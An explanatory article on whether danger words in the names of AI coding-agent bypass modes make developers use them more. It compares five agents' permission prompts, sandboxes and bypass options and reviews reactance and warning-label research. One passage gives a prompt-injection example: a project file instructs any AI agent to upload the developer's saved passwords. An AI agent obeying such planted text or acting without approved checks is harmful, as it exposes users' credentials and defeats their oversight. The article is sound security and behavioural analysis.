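# Do danger warnings on AI safety overrides increase their use?

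## What is a safety override in an AI tool?

A safety override is any control that lets a user switch off or skip a safety check in an AI tool. The clearest examples are in AI coding agents, which are programs that let a language model read files, change them and run commands on a computer. Before a risky step, such an agent normally displays a permission prompt, a request for the user to approve that one action. A bypass mode is a safety override that lets the agent act without asking permission.

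Some companies put a warning in the name of the bypass mode. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a start-up option called `--dangerously-skip-permissions`. The word "dangerously" is a danger label, a word or phrase in an override's name or description that marks it as dangerous. Anthropic presumably put it there to make people hesitate, but it might have no effect, since anyone typing the option may already have decided to use it. It might even make the mode more attractive, if "dangerous" suggests power or expertise.

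No published experiment appears to have varied the danger label on an AI override and counted how many people switched the override on. The available evidence comes from experiments with other warning labels, field studies of computer security warnings, and data on how people use coding agents, so most conclusions about the danger label itself are inferences.

### One small task, with prompts and without

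Suppose a developer using Claude Code in Manual mode asks it to fix a failing login test in a small web project. Anthropic's *Permission modes* says that in this mode Claude Code stops to ask for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or reach the network. New sessions now default to auto mode, where an automated classifier, rather than the user, reviews the agent's actions, but the purpose of the prompts is easier to see in Manual mode.

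The agent first searches the project with `grep` and prints a few files with `cat`. No prompt appears, because both are on Anthropic's built-in list of read-only commands that normally run without approval. The agent then proposes changing a line in the file that checks passwords. Because this is an edit, Claude Code waits for the developer to approve it.

Next the agent tries to run the tests. A box titled "Bash command" (Bash is a common command shell) appears, showing the command, `npm test`, and a short description of its purpose. The developer can answer yes, answer yes and stop future prompts for the same kind of command, answer yes and switch to auto mode, or refuse. If the repair needs a new software package, the installation command reaches the network and brings up another prompt. A ten-minute job can easily produce half a dozen prompts.

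With the bypass mode on, the developer types the same request and can leave the computer while the agent edits the file, installs the package and runs the tests. The agent could also delete a folder of old work or publish the change to a repository that colleagues use, and nobody would see the command before it ran. A few actions still trigger a prompt. If the agent tries to delete a critical directory, such as the user's home folder, Claude Code shows a prompt and refuses the deletion if nobody answers within two minutes. It also shows a prompt for any action that the user has explicitly listed as needing confirmation.

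Besides permission prompts, another protection around a coding agent is the sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the agent can reach or damage. In the code editor Cursor, for example, a sandboxed command can work on the project but cannot freely read protected files, write outside approved folders or contact arbitrary network addresses, as Cursor's *Run modes* explains. Unlike a prompt, a sandbox works even when nobody is there to read it.

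Both protections matter because an agent can make a mistake or somebody can trick it. Prompt injection is an attack in which someone hides instructions in content that the agent reads, such as a web page or a file in a downloaded project, so that the agent follows them as though they came from the user. For example, the web project might contain a text file with instructions for any AI agent to upload the developer's saved passwords. In Manual mode, the upload command would appear in a prompt, and an attentive developer could refuse it. Anthropic warns that the bypass mode offers no protection against prompt injection.

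A sandbox reduces the possible damage but doesn't eliminate it. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, part of the documentation for the coding agent Codex, describes the case of a user who turns off every check but works inside a container, a sealed-off software environment. A malicious project could still steal anything in the container, including the user's Codex credentials.

### The bypass modes of five coding agents

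Every major coding agent has a version of this switch, though the switches differ in what they turn off. The names and warnings below come from the makers' documentation. The Claude Code wording dates from November 2026. The Codex wording comes from the English text of OpenAI's *Command line options*, which matches the Chinese version OpenAI published in September. The entries for Copilot CLI, from GitHub's *Allowing tools*, and for Cursor date from the summer of 2026. The Gemini CLI entry, from Google's *Core concepts*, dates from February.

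| Tool | Name of the bypass mode | What it switches off | Documented warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | `bypassPermissions`, or the option `--dangerously-skip-permissions` | Nearly all permission prompts and safety checks | A dialog at first use asks the user to accept responsibility; use only in isolated environments |
| Codex | `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox`, or `--yolo` | All permission prompts and the sandbox | "Only use inside an externally hardened environment" |
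| Gemini CLI | YOLO approval mode | Permission prompts for all tools | "High risk, high speed" |
| GitHub Copilot CLI | `--allow-all`, or `--yolo` | Permission prompts for tools, and limits on file paths and web addresses | Consider using a sandbox first |
| Cursor | Run Everything | Permission prompts, the sandbox and the automated classifier | "You accept the risk and want zero prompts" |

Two of these products have since changed. According to ScriptByAI's *Antigravity CLI*, Google announced that Gemini CLI would stop serving free users and individual subscribers on 18 June 2026, and offered them a successor, Antigravity CLI. Nous Research lists a `--dangerously-skip-permissions` option among the successor's launch settings. Cursor's owner, SpaceX, had renamed the editor Grok Build by early December, according to DevOps.com's *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build* (2026).

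Only Claude Code and Codex have the word "dangerously" in the name of the mode. Copilot CLI has no danger word in the name, and GitHub's *Command-line commands* describes the equivalent typed command neutrally, as "Enable all permissions (tools, paths, and URLs)". "YOLO", short for "you only live once", is harder to classify because it hints at recklessness without giving a warning.

The word "danger" also doesn't always appear when a mode removes permission prompts. A Codex user can choose `--ask-for-approval never`, which ends the prompts but keeps the sandbox. This is a bypass mode by the definition used here, but it has a plain name. OpenAI uses its danger label when the sandbox is removed too. Anthropic applies its label to a mode that removes the prompts, whether or not the user has built a sandbox around the agent.

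Some narrower safety overrides also carry danger labels. Codex has `--dangerously-bypass-hook-trust`, which lets small automatic scripts run without the trust record they usually need. In Claude Code, the setting `CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS` removes the prompt that bypass mode still shows before deleting critical directories.

### Name, description and gate

A company that wants to discourage careless use of a bypass mode can change the mode's name, its description or the gate users must pass to turn it on. People tend to call all three "the warning", which makes it hard to tell which of them affects use.

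The name is what the user types, clicks or sees in a menu. Claude Code offers one mode under two names, `--dangerously-skip-permissions` and `--permission-mode bypassPermissions`, which Anthropic treats as equivalent. Only the first contains a danger word. A name is short, and users see it every time they use the override unless they hide it behind a shortcut. In June 2026 GitHub told Copilot CLI users never to create such a shortcut for the tool's allow-all options, because every session would then start with full permissions.

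The description is the text that explains the mode, in the documentation or on the screen. It can include details that don't fit in a name, such as what the agent will be able to do and where it is reasonable to allow that. But many people will never see it. For example, a developer who copies a command from a colleague gets only the name.

A gate is a condition a user must meet before switching on an override. Claude Code has several. The user has to enable the bypass mode when starting the program, and cannot switch to it during a session that began without it. On Linux and macOS, the program will not start in this mode for an account with full administrative rights unless it detects a sandbox. A company's administrators can also block the mode for everyone. In Cline, another coding agent, the user ticks a box marked "YOLO Mode" in the settings. Cline's *YOLO Mode* states that no confirmation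 dialog or further warning follows.

Claude Code's first-use dialog makes the effect of a warning hard to isolate, because the text tells users that they are taking responsibility and the program also closes if they decline. If use of the mode fell after Anthropic introduced such a dialog, the wording might have persuaded people or the interruption might have put them off, and the fall alone wouldn't show which. To measure the effect of a danger label, a researcher has to change the label and keep everything else the same.

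### What "the effect of the label" means

The effect of a danger label is a difference between two shares of users:

effect = (share who switch the mode on when it carries the danger label) − (share who would switch it on under a neutral label)

Both shares must cover the same kind of users and the same mode, with the same description and gate. The effect is negative if the label deters people and positive if, on balance, it attracts them and so works against its apparent purpose.

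But the company normally observes only the first share. Suppose 40 percent of a tool's users switch on a mode with "dangerously" in its name. This table compares that figure with three possibilities for what those users would have done under a neutral name. All the figures in it are invented.

| Danger label | Neutral label | Effect of the label |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | +10 percentage points |
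| 40% | 40% | 0 |
| 40% | 55% | −15 percentage points |

In the last row, the label works rather well, deterring more than a quarter of the people who would otherwise have used the mode. But two users in five still switch it on, and an observer who saw only that number might conclude that the warning had failed, or even that it had encouraged people to use the mode.

Heavy use of a mode labeled dangerous is unsurprising when the mode's purpose is to reduce interruptions. Anthropic presents fewer interruptions as a benefit in its own right in *Permission modes* and elsewhere. In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, it acknowledges that users can't start a large task and walk away with the cautious settings, and mentions that some developers bypass the checks. Someone who has to attend a meeting during a two-hour task has a reason to turn off the prompts, whatever the option is called.

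Comparing products doesn't show how much an override's name affects its use. If more people used Cursor's Run Everything than Claude Code's bypass mode, the plainer name might be the cause, but so might differences in who uses each tool, what it requires before turning the override on, or how often it interrupts users. Counting how often people use each of Claude Code's two names for the mode wouldn't show this either, because users choose which name to use. Those who write `bypassPermissions` into a settings file may have little in common with those who paste a command with the other name from a tutorial.

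A randomised experiment could test whether a danger warning changes how many people use an override. The maker of a new agent could give half of all installations an option called `--dangerously-skip-permissions` and the other half `--skip-permissions`, with identical documentation and dialogs, and count how many people in each half ever used it. The groups would need to be large. If each had 1,000 users, and 40 percent switched on the labelled mode against 37 percent for the neutral one, the estimated effect would be +3 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −1 to +7. The warning might therefore reduce use slightly, have no effect, or increase use by several points. The comparison would also be imperfect because developers share commands online, so some people in the neutral group would soon come across the other name.

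Even a precise average can hide changes in who uses the mode. If, among 1,000 users, the label deters 80 who would have switched the mode on and leads 80 others to switch it on who would have left it alone, the average effect is zero, although the label has changed the behaviour of 160 people. The label would still have done harm if the 80 who switched the mode on were beginners working on their own laptops and the 80 it deterred were experts with good backups.

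Where people use the mode matters as well as whether they use it. Anthropic and OpenAI both tell users to keep their bypass modes inside an isolated environment, not to avoid them altogether. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends `--dangerously-skip-permissions` for unattended work in a container. A label that moved half the users from their laptops into containers, but stopped nobody from using the mode, would show no effect on the measure above and would still prevent a lot of damage.

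## Why might a warning make people want something more?

The best-known explanation is reactance, the urge to restore a freedom that seems to be under threat. The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed it in 1966, and researchers have used it to explain why people sometimes do the opposite of what they're told. But a warning could also attract people who don't resent it, for example because a dangerous tool sounds like a powerful one. These explanations lead to different predictions about the effect of a word like "dangerously".

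### Reactance step by step

*Don't Tread on Me* (Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues, 2026) describes Brehm's theory in four steps: a person has a freedom, something threatens or removes it, the person feels reactance, and the person tries to restore the freedom. An employer could trigger the second step by emailing its developers, "You must never use Claude Code's bypass mode."

The email can provoke reactance only in a developer who knows about the mode and feels able to use it. People can't feel reactance over a freedom they don't believe they have, according to *Psychological Reactance and Persuasive Health Communication* (Reynolds-Tylus, 2019). Someone who first hears of the mode from the email therefore wouldn't feel reactance, at least at first.

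For a developer who does know about the mode, the email is a threat in Brehm's sense, meaning that it makes a freedom harder to exercise but doesn't eliminate it. People tend to react more strongly when a threat is severe and when they sense that someone is trying to persuade them. Brehm also expected more reactance when nothing else could meet the same need, though few researchers have tested this. If he was right, developers who can avoid most prompts through auto mode should mind the email less than those who can't.

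The developer now gets angry and thinks of objections, such as "I know my own machine better than they do." Brehm believed that nobody could measure reactance directly, so for decades researchers inferred it from behaviour. Reynolds-Tylus complains that researchers too often blamed reactance when a message failed. In 2005 Dillard and Shen compared four ways of measuring it, using messages about flossing and student drinking, and found that a combination of anger and negative thoughts worked best. In their method, participants rate how angry, irritated, annoyed and aggravated a message made them, and write down what they thought while reading it. Coders then count the negative thoughts. Dillard and Shen also wrote questions about whether a message felt like a threat to freedom. Later researchers recommended treating that feeling as a separate step before reactance, because a message can also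 annoy readers for other reasons, such as bad grammar.

Finally, the developer tries to restore the freedom. Doing so directly, by switching the mode on, would be a boomerang effect, a change in behaviour opposite to the one the message was meant to produce. Rosenberg and colleagues cite an example from a 1991 experiment by Bensley and Wu, in which strongly worded messages against drinking increased college students' drinking more than mild ones did. The developer might also respond indirectly, by watching a colleague use the mode, coming to like the idea of it more, or deciding that the employer is incompetent, and still leave it off. These indirect responses would not show up in a count of users.

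### How large is the effect?

Two recent meta-analyses, which pool results from many earlier studies, broadly support this sequence. Li and Shi (2025), in *Message effects on psychological reactance*, combined 33 studies from 2005 to 2024. They found that language threatening people's freedom produced more reactance than milder language, with a correlation of .20. Correlations run from −1 to 1, and at .20 the wording accounts for about 4 percent of the variation in reactance between people. The correlation between wording and anger alone was .21, and angrier people were less persuaded (r = −.23).

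*Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) combined 35 studies of health messages with 10,658 participants. It also found that threatening language was associated with a stronger sense of threat, which was associated with more reactance and less persuasion. *Forceful language makes people resist health advice* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the link between reactance and persuasion was consistent but fairly weak, and that results varied a lot between studies. The two meta-analyses probably share many experiments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they were independent.

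Li and Shi's averages allow a rough estimate of how much persuasion a forceful message loses by making people angry:

(effect of forceful wording on anger) × (link between anger and persuasion) = .21 × (−.23) ≈ −.05

This is a small effect. Suppose equal numbers of people read a forceful and a mild version of some advice, and half of all readers follow it. A correlation of −.05 would mean that 47.5 percent follow the forceful version and 52.5 percent follow the mild one. The same multiplication for negative thoughts gives .17 × (−.18), or about −.03. Adding the two results would count part of the effect twice, because anger and negative thoughts tend to occur together.

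The estimate could be wrong in either direction. The .21 is an average of 28 results and the −.23 an average of 42, so they come partly from different messages and readers. Experimenters can randomly assign who reads the forceful version, but not who gets angry. People who disliked the advice from the start may have been both angrier and harder to persuade. If so, the anger had less effect than the calculation implies. Forceful wording might also get people's attention or convince them that a risk is serious, and the calculation leaves out those effects.

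*Two Sides of the Same Quip* (2025) measured threat, reactance and attitude in the same people. The participants were 190 people in the United States who were not yet fully vaccinated against COVID-19, and they read a post that appeared to come from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. One version included the sentence "Please choose to get a COVID-19 vaccine when you are eligible." Another included "You MUST get a COVID-19 vaccine as soon as you are eligible!" The forceful sentence raised the sense of threat by 0.94 points on a seven-point scale. Each additional point of threat was associated with 0.47 more units of reactance, and each unit of reactance with a rating of the vaccines 0.54 points lower. Multiplying the three numbers gives a change of −0.24 points in the vaccine rating, which was also on a seven-point scale. The average rating was 5.98, so the forceful post made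 a favourable audience slightly less favourable.

### Resisting a warning and defying it

Being less persuaded by a warning is different from doing what it warns against. In a hypothetical group of 100 developers, 50 would use a bypass mode with no warning, 30 would use it after a calm warning, and 35 would use it after a bossy warning that annoys some of them. Reactance has reduced the warning's effect by a quarter, but the bossy version still deters 15 people. The warning would boomerang only if more than 50 developers used the mode after seeing it.

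People often blur this distinction. Hong Kong Baptist University's *Ditch the directives*, a press release about Li and Shi's work, describes forceful language as "driving audiences to do the exact opposite of what is requested", but the averages that Li and Shi report show only weaker persuasion. Rode, Dent and Ditto (2022) distinguish the two in *Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives*. They concluded that telling people about the scientific consensus on climate change may cause reactance in conservatives, but found no meta-analytic evidence that it backfires.

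People angered by a warning may still follow it. For *Does Reactance against Cigarette Warning Labels Matter?* (2016), Cho, Thrasher and colleagues surveyed 4,072 smokers in Australia, Canada, Mexico and the United States every four months. They asked how angry, annoyed and irritated the warnings on cigarette packs made the smokers feel, and later whether they had tried to quit. Smokers who reported more of these feelings were more likely to have tried. They were also more likely to avoid looking at the warnings and to say that a warning had stopped them from having a cigarette. Cho and colleagues interpret the anger as a sign of concern about smoking. Because they only observed the smokers, the study can't show that anger helped anyone quit, but it does suggest that anger at a warning is not a reliable sign that someone will ignore it. Developers who complain about the word "dangerously"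 may likewise be taking it seriously.

### What reactance theory implies for "dangerously"

The word "dangerously" describes a risk but doesn't forbid anything. A developer who reads `--dangerously-skip-permissions` is reading the command that turns the mode on, and is clearly still free to use it. Researchers often measure whether people sense a threat to their freedom by asking if they agree with statements such as "The message tried to make a decision for me" and "The message tried to pressure me", both of which appear in *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video*. Few developers seem likely to agree with either statement about the word "dangerously".

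The wording in the experiments was much more controlling than the wording of these overrides. Ma and colleagues sorted it into types, and Petrova lists commands such as "must" and "have to", absolute claims, exclamation marks and explicit statements that the reader has no choice. The name of Claude Code's bypass mode has none of these. OpenAI's description of the equivalent Codex option comes closer, since "Only use inside an externally hardened environment" is an order. If reactance matters here at all, in theory the descriptions should provoke it more than the names.

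Li and Shi also compared messages about the benefits of following advice with messages about the disadvantages of ignoring it. The difference in reactance was close to zero (r = −.02, from 12 results), which suggests that mentioning a bad outcome doesn't provoke people the way an order does. "Dangerously" is more like a mention of a bad outcome than an order. But this evidence is indirect, and the individual experiments that Reynolds-Tylus reviews had mixed results. Some found more reactance to messages about disadvantages, and one found less.

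There are reasons to expect some reactance. Users can guess that the company chose the word to discourage them, and an obvious attempt to persuade can itself provoke people. According to the university's press release, Li and Shi also found stronger reactance to text-only messages and to messages about things people do repeatedly. The name of a command-line option is only text, and some developers type it every day. Wording also affected people's reactions to messages from a machine in *Don't touch that dial*, an experiment about smart thermostats that change the temperature setting. It influenced both their sense of threat and their anger. People who got a reason for the change were less angry than those who didn't, with average scores of 1.49 and 1.77.

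By the same reasoning, "never use this" should provoke more reactance than "dangerously", and an employer's ban should provoke even more. But the effect of a ban seems to depend on whether it looks final. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, told 76 students that lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. Some also read that the government would definitely lower the limits, and others that it would probably do so, pending a vote by officials. Among frequent drivers, those told the change was certain liked the lower limits more than a comparison group did, while those told it was only probable liked them less.

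In a second experiment, with 258 Americans, Laurin and colleagues described a ban on using a phone while driving. When the ban was certain, people said using a phone at the wheel mattered less to them. When the ban had even a small chance of failing, they said it mattered more. Neither effect appeared when the ban applied to India instead of the United States. Both experiments measured attitudes, not behaviour, but they suggest that an employer who merely announces a rule against the bypass mode may get more resentment than one whose administrators block it for everyone.

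The permission prompts may also threaten a developer's freedom more than the label does. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), 599 participants used an AI system that never, occasionally or often refused to answer. They were less satisfied with refusals than with made-up answers, even though they recognised that the made-up answers were less accurate. Explaining the refusals helped when they were rare but not when they were frequent. The comparison is loose because a permission prompt only pauses the work, and the researchers measured satisfaction, not reactance. Still, a developer who resents constant interruptions has a reason to turn on the bypass mode, whatever it is called.

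### Attraction without resentment

If "dangerously" does attract people, then, reactance may not be the main reason. The forbidden-fruit effect is a rise in the appeal of something because it carries a warning or a ban, and it could arise in several other ways. (Brad Bushman's experiments with labels on violent television, among others, tested whether it happens at all.)

People may treat danger as a sign of power. A developer might reason that a mode with such an alarming name must remove every obstacle, and in this case would be largely right. In *Counterfinality*, Schumpe, Bélanger and colleagues (2018) tested the more general idea that a method seems better at achieving one goal when it harms another. They showed 49 students a mouthwash label with the slogan "It burns – but it kills the germs" or "No burn - still kills the germs". Those who saw the burning version thought the mouthwash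 would work better.

But people can think a product works better without wanting it more. When Schumpe and colleagues repeated the comparison with 200 people online, the burning mouthwash again seemed more effective, though the difference was smaller. People who thought it more effective also liked it more, but overall, liking and willingness to buy were practically the same for both versions (r = −.01). Presumably the prospect of a burning mouth put people off about as much as the apparent strength attracted them. A danger label on a bypass mode could likewise make the mode seem more capable without getting more people to use it.

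The inference may be strongest in people who care about both goals. In another of the experiments, 144 people judged a fitness programme. The more painful they thought it was, the more effective they expected it to be, but this link was clear only among those who valued both fitness and comfort. The equivalent here would be a developer who badly wants to finish faster and also worries about losing files.

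Schumpe and Leander (2025), in *Rebels for a Reason*, go further and argue that this mechanism explains reactance itself, since breaking a rule also harms one goal to serve another. They mention a pilot study in which people read about the negative consequences of their own harmful behaviour. People with little commitment to their goal became less willing to continue, while those with a strong commitment became more willing. This preliminary evidence fits the possibility that a label could deter casual users and encourage determined ones while the average stays the same.

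It can be hard to tell afterwards whether people wanted something more because they resented a restriction or because they inferred that the thing was powerful. When Dade County in Florida banned detergents containing phosphates in 1972, some people smuggled them in from neighbouring counties. The marketing researcher Michael Mazis found that residents of Miami, where the ban applied, rated phosphate detergents as better cleaners than residents of Tampa did. He attributed this to reactance. Schumpe and colleagues argue that their own theory explains it equally well. People in Miami may also have tried the substitutes and found them worse.

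Some people may enjoy the risk. Schumpe and Leander describe research in which people who seek strong sensations became less willing to support political violence once they saw a peaceful but exciting alternative. Excitement was evidently part of the appeal. If it also attracts some developers, "YOLO" should appeal to them at least as much as "dangerously", since it suggests daring without mentioning harm.

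Others may want to be seen using an option their colleagues fear. When Schumpe and colleagues asked 96 people why they got a tattoo, the answers included "to show off" and "to rebel against my parents". An option in a terminal window is less visible than a tattoo, but developers share their screens, publish their scripts and post about their tools.

Curiosity would work differently, because it depends on what the user doesn't know. "Dangerously" implies a hazard without naming it, and some people will want to find out what it is. The closest evidence concerns attention. The University of Erfurt's *New Study on Reactance in Health Communication* describes an experiment by Sprengholz, Tannert and Betsch, who asked meat-eaters to give up meat and then had them search a grid of letters for words. The more the request had annoyed them, the more words like "sausage" and "schnitzel" they found.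 A message against something can evidently draw people's attention to it, but the participants already knew what these foods were, and the experiment didn't test curiosity.

People can also learn from a warning that an option exists. A beginner who reads "never run this with `--dangerously-skip-permissions`" in a tutorial now knows how to turn off the permission prompts. They could have learned this from a neutral sentence too, so the danger word contributes only if it makes people notice the option more, remember it better or talk about it more often.

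If an experiment found that a danger label increased use, researchers could tell these explanations apart, because each implies a larger increase for certain labels and would be hard to reconcile with certain results.

| Explanation | What should strengthen it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Reactance | An order or ban, such as "never use this" | Use rises, but anger and the sense of threat don't |
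| Inferred power | A danger that sounds like the price of speed or fewer limits | Users don't think the labelled mode is any more capable |
| Excitement | Daring or playful wording, such as "YOLO" | Thrill-seekers respond no more than other people |
| Status | A name that colleagues can see | The effect is just as large when people work in private |
| Curiosity | A vague warning that leaves the danger unexplained | A full explanation of the risk doesn't reduce the effect |
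| Learning that the mode exists | A prominent warning in a place that beginners look | The effect is just as large among people who already knew |

A company could collect most of this evidence by adding a few survey questions to the randomised trial of two option names. Its usage records would also help, because a curious developer should try the mode once or twice and lose interest, whereas one who believes it is more capable should keep using it as long as it seems to get the work done faster.

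## When have warning labels attracted people?

Several experiments have found that warning labels make people want the labeled item more. Most concern entertainment, especially violent television and video games, and most measured what people said they wanted. When researchers measured what people chose, or used realistic packaging, the effect was often weaker or absent.

### Violent television

Brad Bushman and Angela Stack published the best-known of these experiments in 1996. They tested whether a warning makes a violent film more appealing, as "forbidden fruit", or less appealing, as "tainted fruit" that people avoid because it could harm them. American college students read one-paragraph descriptions of twelve invented films, and the researchers measured how much the students wanted to watch them.

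Ruth Wren's *Forbidden Fruit vs. Tainted Fruit* summarises three experiments. In the first, warnings increased interest in violent films, especially when they came from the U.S. Surgeon General, the federal government's chief spokesperson on public health. In the second, Bushman and Stack also measured how prone people were to reactance, using statements such as "if I am told what to do, I often do the opposite". People with high scores were especially interested in violent films that carried a warning.

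In the third experiment, a warning label attracted people more than an information label did. The information label read "this film contains some violence", and the warning label added "viewer discretion is advised". This slightly weakens the argument that "dangerously" is too unlike an order to provoke anyone, because "viewer discretion is advised" is hardly an order either.

Attributing a warning to an authority such as the Surgeon General makes the risk more believable, which should put people off, but also puts more pressure on them to comply, which should increase reactance. For violent films, the pressure apparently had the larger effect. If the same were true of coding agents, a danger word should attract more people when the tool's maker puts it in the name of an option than when a colleague uses it in a message.

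Bushman ran a larger version in 2006, with 900 people aged 9 to 77 in five age groups. He again used short descriptions of twelve invented films and printed the labels in bold capitals between asterisks. Warning labels made the violent films more attractive than information labels or no label did, while information labels did not raise interest. But Decock and Van Looy (2011), in *Forbidden or Promising Fruit?*, point out that Bushman labelled only violent programmes. The experiment therefore can't show whether a warning would make people want something that didn't already appeal to them.

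The average effect across studies is small and varies by sex and age. In 2003, Bushman and Joanne Cantor pooled the research on ratings for films, television, games and music. The average effect in their analysis was .25 among boys and men and .003, practically nothing, among girls and women, according to *Effects of Media Ratings on Children and Adolescents* (Gosselt, De Jong and Van Hoof, 2012). Labels tended to put off children under 8 and attract older ones, and the attraction peaked at about age 22, which is younger than most professional developers.

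Alcohol is the other early example that researchers cite. In 1992 Snyder and Blood reported that the Surgeon General's warning on alcohol advertisements might make the drinks more attractive to college students. In *Effects of Warning and Information Labels on Consumption*, Bushman (1998) cited this finding and his own research on violent television as evidence that warnings from authorities attract more consumers than they repel. But MacKinnon and Lapin tested for the alcohol effect in 1998 and did not reproduce it. Without the alcohol finding, Bushman's generalisation depends on the television research alone, and his next experiment, on food, didn't clearly support the generalisation.

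### Wanting cream cheese and choosing it

Bushman recruited 360 psychology students, half of them women, and told them they were evaluating cream cheese for a consumer research project. Of the three kinds, the full-fat cheese got 90 percent of its calories from fat, the "light" cheese 64 percent, and the fat-free cheese none.

He randomly assigned 120 students to each of three conditions. One group saw no labels. Another saw an information label, such as "In this product, 90% of the calories come from fat." The third saw the same information plus a warning that cited the Surgeon General as saying that eating high-fat food increases the risk of heart disease. All three cheeses carried the label, so the third group saw the heart disease warning even on the fat-free one. To hide the experiment's purpose, the researchers told students that an ethics committee had required the labels.

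Bushman had each student rate how much they wanted to taste each cheese, on a scale from 1 to 10. The student then picked one and ate it on a small bagel.

This table shows the results as d, the difference between two groups in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| Comparison | Wanting the full-fat cheese | Choosing a cheese |
|---|---|---|
| Information label against no label | 0.27 lower | 0.22 towards less fat |
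| Warning label against no label | 0.09 lower (could be chance) | 0.24 towards less fat |
| Warning label against information label | 0.18 higher (could be chance) | 0.03 towards less fat (could be chance) |

Bushman reports five of these six numbers. For the other, the effect of a warning on wanting compared with no label, he gives only the test statistic, t = 0.85, and says that there was no difference. His other values of d fit the formula d = 2t/√df, where df is the number of degrees of freedom, so the missing one is:

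d = 2 × 0.85 / √354 ≈ 0.09

The warned students wanted the full-fat cheese very slightly less than the students who saw no label. This follows from the other comparisons, because the no-label group's desire for the cheese exceeded the information group's by a wider margin than the warned group's did.

People wanted the cheese more with the warning label than with the information label, but the difference fell short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p < .10, where researchers normally require p < .05). Bushman's claim that warning people "only made them want to eat the fatty product more" is true only for that comparison. According to the experiment, removing the warning but keeping the fact about calories might make people want the cheese less, while removing the whole label would leave desire about the same.

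Warned students picked lower-fat cheese than students who saw no label, the opposite of a boomerang effect. Students who saw only the information also picked lower-fat cheese than the no-label group. The effect was modest. The difference between men and women was about three times as large (d = 0.74), with 49 percent of men and 18 percent of women taking the full-fat cheese.

People may not choose what they most want, because they also weigh other things. A student might rate the full-fat cheese a 9 and the light one a 7, but remember the warning about heart disease and take the light one. An experimenter who collected only the ratings would not learn that the warning had worked. Most of the evidence for the forbidden fruit effect consists of such ratings.

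Bushman offers two reasons why his warning might have worked on food when his earlier ones had backfired on television. People often believe that television violence harms other viewers but not themselves, while few believe that about fatty food. An acceptable substitute, light cream cheese, was also on the same table at no extra cost. Both reasons would matter for a bypass mode. A developer who has run an agent without prompts for months and never lost a file may feel as safe as the television viewers did. But Claude Code's auto mode is a reasonable substitute, since it removes most of the interruptions and keeps some of the checks.

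The last row of the table is closest to the question about "dangerously". The name `--skip-permissions` already describes what the option does, much as the information label showed students how much fat they would eat. Adding "dangerously" makes the name more like a warning label. In Bushman's experiment, adding the warning may have made students want the food slightly more, and it made practically no difference to what they chose. With 120 students in each group, though, the experiment could have missed a small effect on choice.

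The experiment also can't show that reactance was involved. Bushman didn't ask students whether they felt someone was threatening their freedom, because he thought the question would give away his purpose. And the warning label added both an authority and a personal risk, so either could have caused any difference there was.

### Age ratings on films and games

Other researchers have tested the labels that tell parents which films and games are suitable for children. Nije Bijvank, Konijn and others (2009) gave 310 Dutch children aged 7 to 17 descriptions of twelve video games, half of them violent, with an age rating or a content label. According to Decock and Van Looy, the children most wanted to play the games with the most restrictive ratings, and labels for violent content also made games more attractive. The effect was stronger in children who were more aggressive or more prone to reactance.

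Gosselt and colleagues suspected that the experimental method produced these results. In most of the earlier experiments, people read a few lines about a product and then saw a very prominent label, while in a shop they would see a colourful cover with a small symbol in the corner. The table below lists the nine experiments Gosselt and colleagues reviewed.

| Year | What people saw | Participants | Did ratings or warnings attract them? |
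|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 175-word synopses of four invented films | 65 Americans aged 15–18 | No |
| 1992 | A list of nine rock album titles | 65 British college students | Yes |
| 1992 | Real covers of two albums | 145 Americans aged 11–15 | No, the labels put them off |
| 1996 | A paragraph about each of twelve invented films | 360 American college students | Yes |
| 1997 | A sentence about each television programme | 297 Americans aged 5–14 | Boys only |
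| 1998 | A sentence about each television programme | 374 Americans aged 5–15 | With one rating system only |
| 1998 | A paragraph about each of twelve films | 105 Americans, average age 21.6 | Yes |
| 2006 | A paragraph about each of twelve invented films | 900 Americans aged 9–77 | Yes |
| 2009 | A paragraph about each of twelve video games | 310 Dutch people aged 7–17 | Yes |

Some of these experiments used strong labels. In the experiment with nine album titles, students who read that one was "the only album declared legally obscene in Great Britain" ranked it higher. They knew only the album's title and this one sentence about it, so it isn't surprising that the sentence affected them.

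Gosselt and colleagues ran their own experiment with 657 Dutch pupils aged 9 to 11 or 13 to 15. Each pupil saw the real covers of ten little-known DVDs or games on a laptop, for ten seconds each. The researchers varied the symbols on six of the covers, keeping the symbols' usual size and position. Some covers carried an age rating, and some carried symbols for violence, sex and bad language. The pupils then answered four questions about how appealing each DVD or game seemed, on a ten-point scale.

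The age ratings had no measurable effect. Average appeal was 6.00 for covers with no rating, 6.02 for covers rated as suitable for the pupil's age, and 6.01 for covers rated as too old for the pupil. The content symbols slightly reduced appeal, from 6.08 to 5.94, though this could be chance. The reduction was clearer among the younger pupils, from 6.45 to 6.12. Gosselt and colleagues repeated the analysis with the 270 pupils who scored relatively high on both reactance and sensation seeking, who should be the most tempted by forbidden content, and again found no effect.

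This is good evidence that ordinary ratings on ordinary packaging don't attract children much. The experiment was large enough to have a good chance of detecting even the smallest effect Bushman and Cantor reported. Perhaps many pupils never noticed the symbols, but the younger ones must have noticed some, because they liked the covers less.

But realism can't be the whole explanation. The 1980 experiment used only written synopses and found no attraction, while Decock and Van Looy found some using realistic covers, in a study of 20 minors and 21 adults in Belgium. They made six game covers, each in four versions: without a label, with the European 18+ symbol, with the symbol for violence, and with an invented "extreme" symbol showing a skull and bones. Participants saw pairs of covers and chose the game they would rather buy or play, 240 times in all.

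Each version appeared in 20 pairs, and minors chose a version with a label 1.41 more times than one without, a difference of about 7 percentage points. The labels made no difference among the 21 adults, but that is too few people to rule out a small effect. The cover picture mattered far more than any label. Participants preferred dark, serious covers, such as an alien looming over a ruined city, to friendlier ones, such as a panda with a soap bubble. They chose the dark covers 7.95 more times out of 20, a difference of about 40 percentage points.

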